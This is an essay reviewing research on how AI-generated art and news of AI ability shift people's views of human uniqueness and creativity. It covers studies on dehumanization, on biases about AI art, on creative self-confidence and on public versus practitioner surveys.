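AI art could change people's idea of what is human in several ways. They might think less of human abilities, as Hofstadter did when a mazurka by the program EMI made him doubt Chopin's depth. They might decide that writing a tune is no longer distinctively human but meaning something by it is. Or they might widen the word "creative" to cover machines. Any of these changes can happen without the others. For example, someone who calls Suno creative may admire Neil Young as much as ever, and someone else may decide that feelings are what make us human to avoid calling Suno creative.

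### Moving the line

People were revising their idea of what is human long before generative models. In 1960, when many scientists defined humans as the animals that make tools, Jane Goodall saw wild chimpanzees strip the leaves from twigs and use the twigs to fish for termites. When she told her mentor, Louis Leakey, he replied that scientists would now have to redefine tools, redefine man, or accept chimpanzees as human.

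Calculation lost its prestige before computers existed. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony produced huge tables of logarithms by dividing the work into steps so simple that most of his staff only had to add and subtract. The historian Lorraine Daston has argued that projects like this turned calculation from a sign of intelligence into drudgery.

Once a machine can do something, people tend to stop counting it as intelligence. This is often called the AI effect, and the computer scientist Larry Tesler joked that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Chess is the best-known case. In 1958 the computing pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In 1996, when Garry Kasparov was playing an earlier version of Deep Blue, the cognitive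 scientist Douglas Hofstadter told The New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't.

When a machine does something people thought only humans could do, it is sometimes reasonable for them to correct their idea of what is distinctively human. People who said that Deep Blue wasn't thinking could point to the way it searched millions of positions. Those who say a song generator is only matching patterns have less justification, because they know much less about how it works.

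Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, then both at Stanford, noticed a similar reaction when AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players. People seemed defensive and kept turning the conversation to what AI couldn't yet do (Simmons, 2023, *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*). Santoro and Monin tested this reaction in five studies with 5,111 people.

The researchers began with a list of 20 human attributes. They expected people to see ten of these as shared with AI, including using logic, using language and remembering things. The other ten, which they thought distinctive to humans, included having a sense of humour, being moral, feeling love and having relationships. The 200 people they surveyed rated humans above AI on all 20, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

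For the main test, about 400 people read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and about 400 others read one about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes, such as love and morality, as more essential than those who had read about trees did. Santoro and Monin had also expected the AI group to rate the shared attributes, such as logic, as less essential, but they did not.

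Further studies tested other explanations, such as participants guessing what the researchers wanted to hear. Telling people that AI was improving was enough to produce the effect. But a test with 400 people in each group can reliably detect a difference as small as a fifth of a standard deviation, so a reliable effect may still be small. Participants gave their ratings soon after reading, so it is unclear whether the effect lasted a week.

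These studies may also be out of date. Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin note that their participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT became widely known. They ask whether people who now use such programs every day would still feel threatened. Some of the attributes Santoro and Monin called distinctive, such as having a personality, may look less so to people who regularly talk with chatbots.

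The 20 attributes did not include creativity, or making music or art. The closest was "having culture". So the studies show that news about AI can change people's idea of what is human, but not whether that idea includes songwriting.

*Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, by another group of researchers, reports the result that Santoro and Monin had expected but did not get. It covers three experiments with 920 people on a Chinese survey platform. In one of them, some participants read that systems such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency, the ability to think, plan and act. Others read that robots were still in their infancy, with the Roomba vacuum cleaner as an example, and a third group read nothing.

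Participants then rated seven abilities, including planning and thought, on a scale from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans). The average rating was 5.20 for people who had read about primitive robots, 5.01 for those who had read nothing and 4.65 for those who had read about capable robots. The gap between the highest and lowest averages is 0.59 standard deviations, a moderate effect. In a later experiment, ratings for the capacity to feel did not change.

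The two teams may disagree because they asked different questions. Santoro and Monin asked how essential each attribute was to being human. On the Chinese scale, people had to compare humans with robots. Someone who learned that robots plan well might choose a lower number because planning now seemed essential to robots too, even if they still thought it as important to humans as ever.

### Thinking less of people

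People can come to see an ability as less unique to humans without thinking less of their own ability. In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2024), participants rated their own capacity to act and to feel, and how uniquely human those capacities were, before and after seeing a language model's responses. Afterwards they rated their own minds more highly but thought both capacities less uniquely human.

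The change in uniqueness makes sense, since someone impressed by a chatbot has a reason to think that people aren't the only ones who can reason or write. It is harder to explain why people would feel more capable after reading a chatbot's answers. The model's limits may have reminded them of what they could do themselves, but a before-and-after comparison can't easily separate that from the effect of answering the same questions twice.

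A survey of teenagers also suggests that people see humans as less unique mainly because they have a higher opinion of machines. Pan, Xu and Ward's *Exploring Associations Among AI Usage, Anthropomorphism, and Perceived Human Uniqueness in Adolescents* reports how 487 people aged 13 to 19 rated humans and AI from 0 to 10 in the autumn of 2024. For the ability to plan and act on purpose, humans averaged 8.4 and AI 4.6. For the ability to feel, the averages were 8.7 and 2.7. Heavier users of AI saw a smaller gap because they rated AI higher, while their ratings of humans did not differ reliably from other teenagers'.

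The survey can't show that using AI caused this, because teenagers who already think highly of AI may use it more. It also counted activities like unlocking a phone with one's face as AI use, so heavy users did not necessarily talk to chatbots.

Teenagers who readily see minds in things that have none, for example by saying that the wind has intentions, did rate humans lower than others did, and they rated AI higher. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, found a similar pattern in experiments. Their explanation is that most people think a humanlike machine has some sort of mind, but less of one than a person has. If they begin to think of the machine and people as the same kind of thing, their estimate of people's minds shifts towards the machine's lower level. Kim and McGill call this assimilation-induced dehumanization.

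In the first study, 195 people watched a short film of Atlas, a two-legged robot, either dancing or doing parkour, an acrobatic way of running over obstacles. Both groups then read the same description of the robot's use in rescue work. Those who had seen it dance attributed more of a mind to it and were more willing to support proposals that would treat workers badly, such as replacing factory meals with shakes, housing staff in tiny capsule rooms and tracking their every movement with wristbands. Both groups were mostly against the proposals, but support on a seven-point scale averaged 3.04 in the dance group and 2.64 in the parkour group, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations.

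A second study with 451 people tested whether the effect depended on how similar to humans the robot seemed. Some participants read about an ordinary rescue robot, while others also read that it could see infrared, ultraviolet, X-rays and heat. Everyone then rated statements about people in general, such as that they are mechanical and cold, like a robot. Higher scores meant participants saw less humanity in people.

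| Description of the robot | After the dancing film | After the parkour film |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rescue robot | 3.32 | 2.99 |
| Also has X-ray and other superhuman vision | 2.83 | 3.16 |

People who watched the ordinary robot dance thought less of humans than people who watched it do parkour. When the robot had superhuman vision, the effect reversed. Kim and McGill explain this with older research on comparison. People who compare themselves with the racing driver Niki Lauda come to think of themselves as more athletic, because he seems close enough to belong to the same group, but comparing themselves with Michael Jordan has the opposite effect, because he is so far above them that they fall short. Similarly, a robot with X-ray vision is plainly not one of us, so people notice what makes humans different.

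This explains the first column of the table better than the second. X-ray vision should also set the parkour robot apart from people, yet that robot's score rose slightly, perhaps by chance. Still, dancing is the closest these experiments on dehumanisation come to art. If Kim and McGill are right, a song generator that seems to grieve would be more likely to lower people's view of humans than a system that proves theorems no mathematician could, but they did not test this with songs.

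All these experiments measured reactions to a few minutes' reading or watching. The Oxford Internet Institute's project description, *The Social Effects of AI Interaction*, says that little is known about how prolonged use of AI affects people's perceptions of other people. Examples from games are mixed. Lee Sedol, who had called AlphaGo creative, retired from professional Go in 2019, saying that even if he became the best player, there was an entity that could not be defeated. But people still admire Magnus Carlsen, even though computers have been better at chess than any human for about two decades.

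### Comparisons with AI art

It is hard to find experiments in which people see or hear AI songs, poems or pictures and then say what they think of human creativity in general. In the closest ones, participants give their opinion of a particular human work or of their own talent.

Horton, White and Iyengar (2023), in *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, showed people two paintings in turn. The first was labelled as AI-made for some people and human-made for others. The second looked the same in both cases and was always labelled as human-made. Of 789 participants, those in an experiment on creativity rated its creativity 4.85 on average after the AI label and 4.62 after the human one. In a representative sample of 709 Americans, who saw pairs drawn from a larger set, the averages were 5.14 and 4.95.

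These differences are less than a fifth of a standard deviation, and the human painting did not reliably gain in estimated price. Where it did gain, the cause is probably a contrast effect, like the way a grey square looks lighter beside a black one. People marked down the painting with the AI label, and the next one looked better by comparison. Someone could judge one painting this way without changing their view of what humans can do.

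The same contrast affected how people divided credit. In another experiment, 527 people saw a painting described as a collaboration between an artist called Avery Taylor and an AI program. Those who had just seen a painting labelled as AI-made thought Taylor had done 54% of the work, compared with 37% for those who had just seen one labelled as human-made. So a musician who uses Suno might get more credit if listeners compare the song with fully AI-generated ones.

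AI art can also raise people's opinion of themselves. Reich and Teeny (2025), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, showed people a joke, drawing, poem or story labelled as the work of either an AI or another survey participant. The work was identical under both labels. People then rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were that they could have done better.

| Work | Confidence after the AI label | Confidence after the human label | Difference in standard deviations |
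|---|---|---|---|
| Joke | 3.71 | 3.24 | 0.27 |
| Drawing | 4.07 | 3.00 | 0.56 |
| Poem | 3.74 | 2.91 | 0.49 |
| Story | 5.00 | 3.90 | 0.67 |

The poem was by Robert Frost, so some of these people were confident that they could improve on his work because they thought a program had written it. After reading the story, 23.5% of those who thought an AI had written it were willing to write a story themselves, compared with 14.5% of the others.

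In a further study, about 400 people wrote captions for a cartoon after seeing one labelled as AI or human work. Those who had seen the AI label thought their own captions were funnier, but three judges who didn't know which label each person had seen found no difference between the two groups' captions.

These results are unlike Hofstadter's feeling of being diminished. Reich and Teeny's explanation is that most people think AI is worse than humans at creative work, so they find the comparison flattering. The effect disappeared when the text was a factual paragraph about rain, which people thought AI could write as well as humans. These participants were relying on AI's reputation, whereas Hofstadter had already been persuaded by the mazurka itself.

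In two supplementary studies, people were less confident in their own creativity when Reich and Teeny described the AI as emotionally deep or authentic than when they described it as lacking those qualities. So the confidence boost from the AI label may shrink, or even reverse, as people come to respect AI's work. The main experiments also had no group that saw the work without a label, so we can't tell how much the AI label raised confidence and how much the human label lowered it.

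Neither of these teams used music, and both told participants that AI had made the work. Outside the laboratory, people often don't know. Chen and colleagues found that people usually mistake the AI pictures they love for human ones. The AI works most likely to change people's minds about human creativity therefore often give them no reason to reconsider, because they think a human made them.

### Widening the word "creative"

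Part of the evidence that people now call machines creative is that the phrase "creative AI" has become more common in Google's collection of books. Pearson and colleagues found a similar rise in a collection of billions of words of online news from 2010 to 2022. In both collections, they compared the phrase with "creative musician", "creative painter" and "creative engineer".

One problem with this evidence is that people now write about AI much more often. Suppose a newspaper mentions AI 10,000 times in one year and uses the phrase "creative AI" 20 times. If it mentions AI 100,000 times a few years later and uses the phrase 200 times, the phrase appears ten times as often but still makes up one in 500 mentions. Its writers are no more inclined than before to call AI creative. A better measure would be the share of mentions of AI that describe it as creative.

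The news figures are also raw counts, and the collection holds more articles from later years, so the count for nearly any phrase about technology would rise. Comparing the phrase with "creative musician" doesn't help much, because most people assume that musicians are creative and seldom say so. Both searches stop in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out and before most people had heard of Suno, so they can't show how people reacted to the songs and pictures that made the question urgent.

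A survey is a more direct way to find out. In 2025, Loakman and Lin surveyed 212 members of the public and 76 practitioners (people who research or develop AI) for *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026). Respondents answered on a scale from 1 (strongest no) to 5 (strongest yes).

| Is AI capable of... | Public average | Practitioner average |
|---|---|---|
| being creative? | 1.50 | 2.53 |
| generating art? | 1.61 | 2.49 |
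| thinking and being conscious? | 1.44 | 2.22 |

On the question about creativity, 74% of the public gave the strongest possible no, compared with 32% of practitioners. Most practitioners, the people who build these systems, didn't say yes either, but they were far less certain. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may have a thinner idea of creativity, in which new combinations of existing ideas are enough. If so, the disagreement is partly about what the word means. Practitioners may also know more about what the systems can do, or have a stake in thinking well of them.

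The public averages are almost the same for creativity and consciousness. We would expect this if many people assume, as the intentional agency condition requires, that only a conscious being can be creative. But respondents may also have been expressing a general dislike of AI, which could make them reluctant to credit it with either quality. In the same survey, 83% of the public thought AI's present effect on society was negative, and 90% opposed training it on public data without consent.

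The sample was also more hostile to AI than most. Loakman and Lin recruited people through university email lists, social media and a website where people swap surveys, and most respondents were European. Only 10% of their public respondents expected AI to have a good effect in the long term, compared with 17% in a 2024 Pew Research Center survey of more than 5,000 Americans. The true share of people who firmly deny that AI can be creative may be well below 74%. Because Loakman and Lin ran a single survey, we can't tell from it whether the share is rising or falling.

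People also seem less willing to deny that a machine can make art when they are looking at a particular picture than when they are asked in general. In 2018 or earlier, Horton and colleagues showed one group 28 pictures, all labelled as AI-made, and asked whether each was art. Of that group, 87% counted the vast majority of the pictures as art, although people who saw no labels were more likely to do so.

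Even so, people can call a picture art without calling the program that made it creative. *Beyond ethics and aesthetics* describes how viewers commonly see AI as a tool, like a brush or a camera, and treat the person who used it as the author. A listener who thinks of Suno this way can love the MEOMURU ballad and give Glorywave all the credit without changing their idea of creativity or of what is human.
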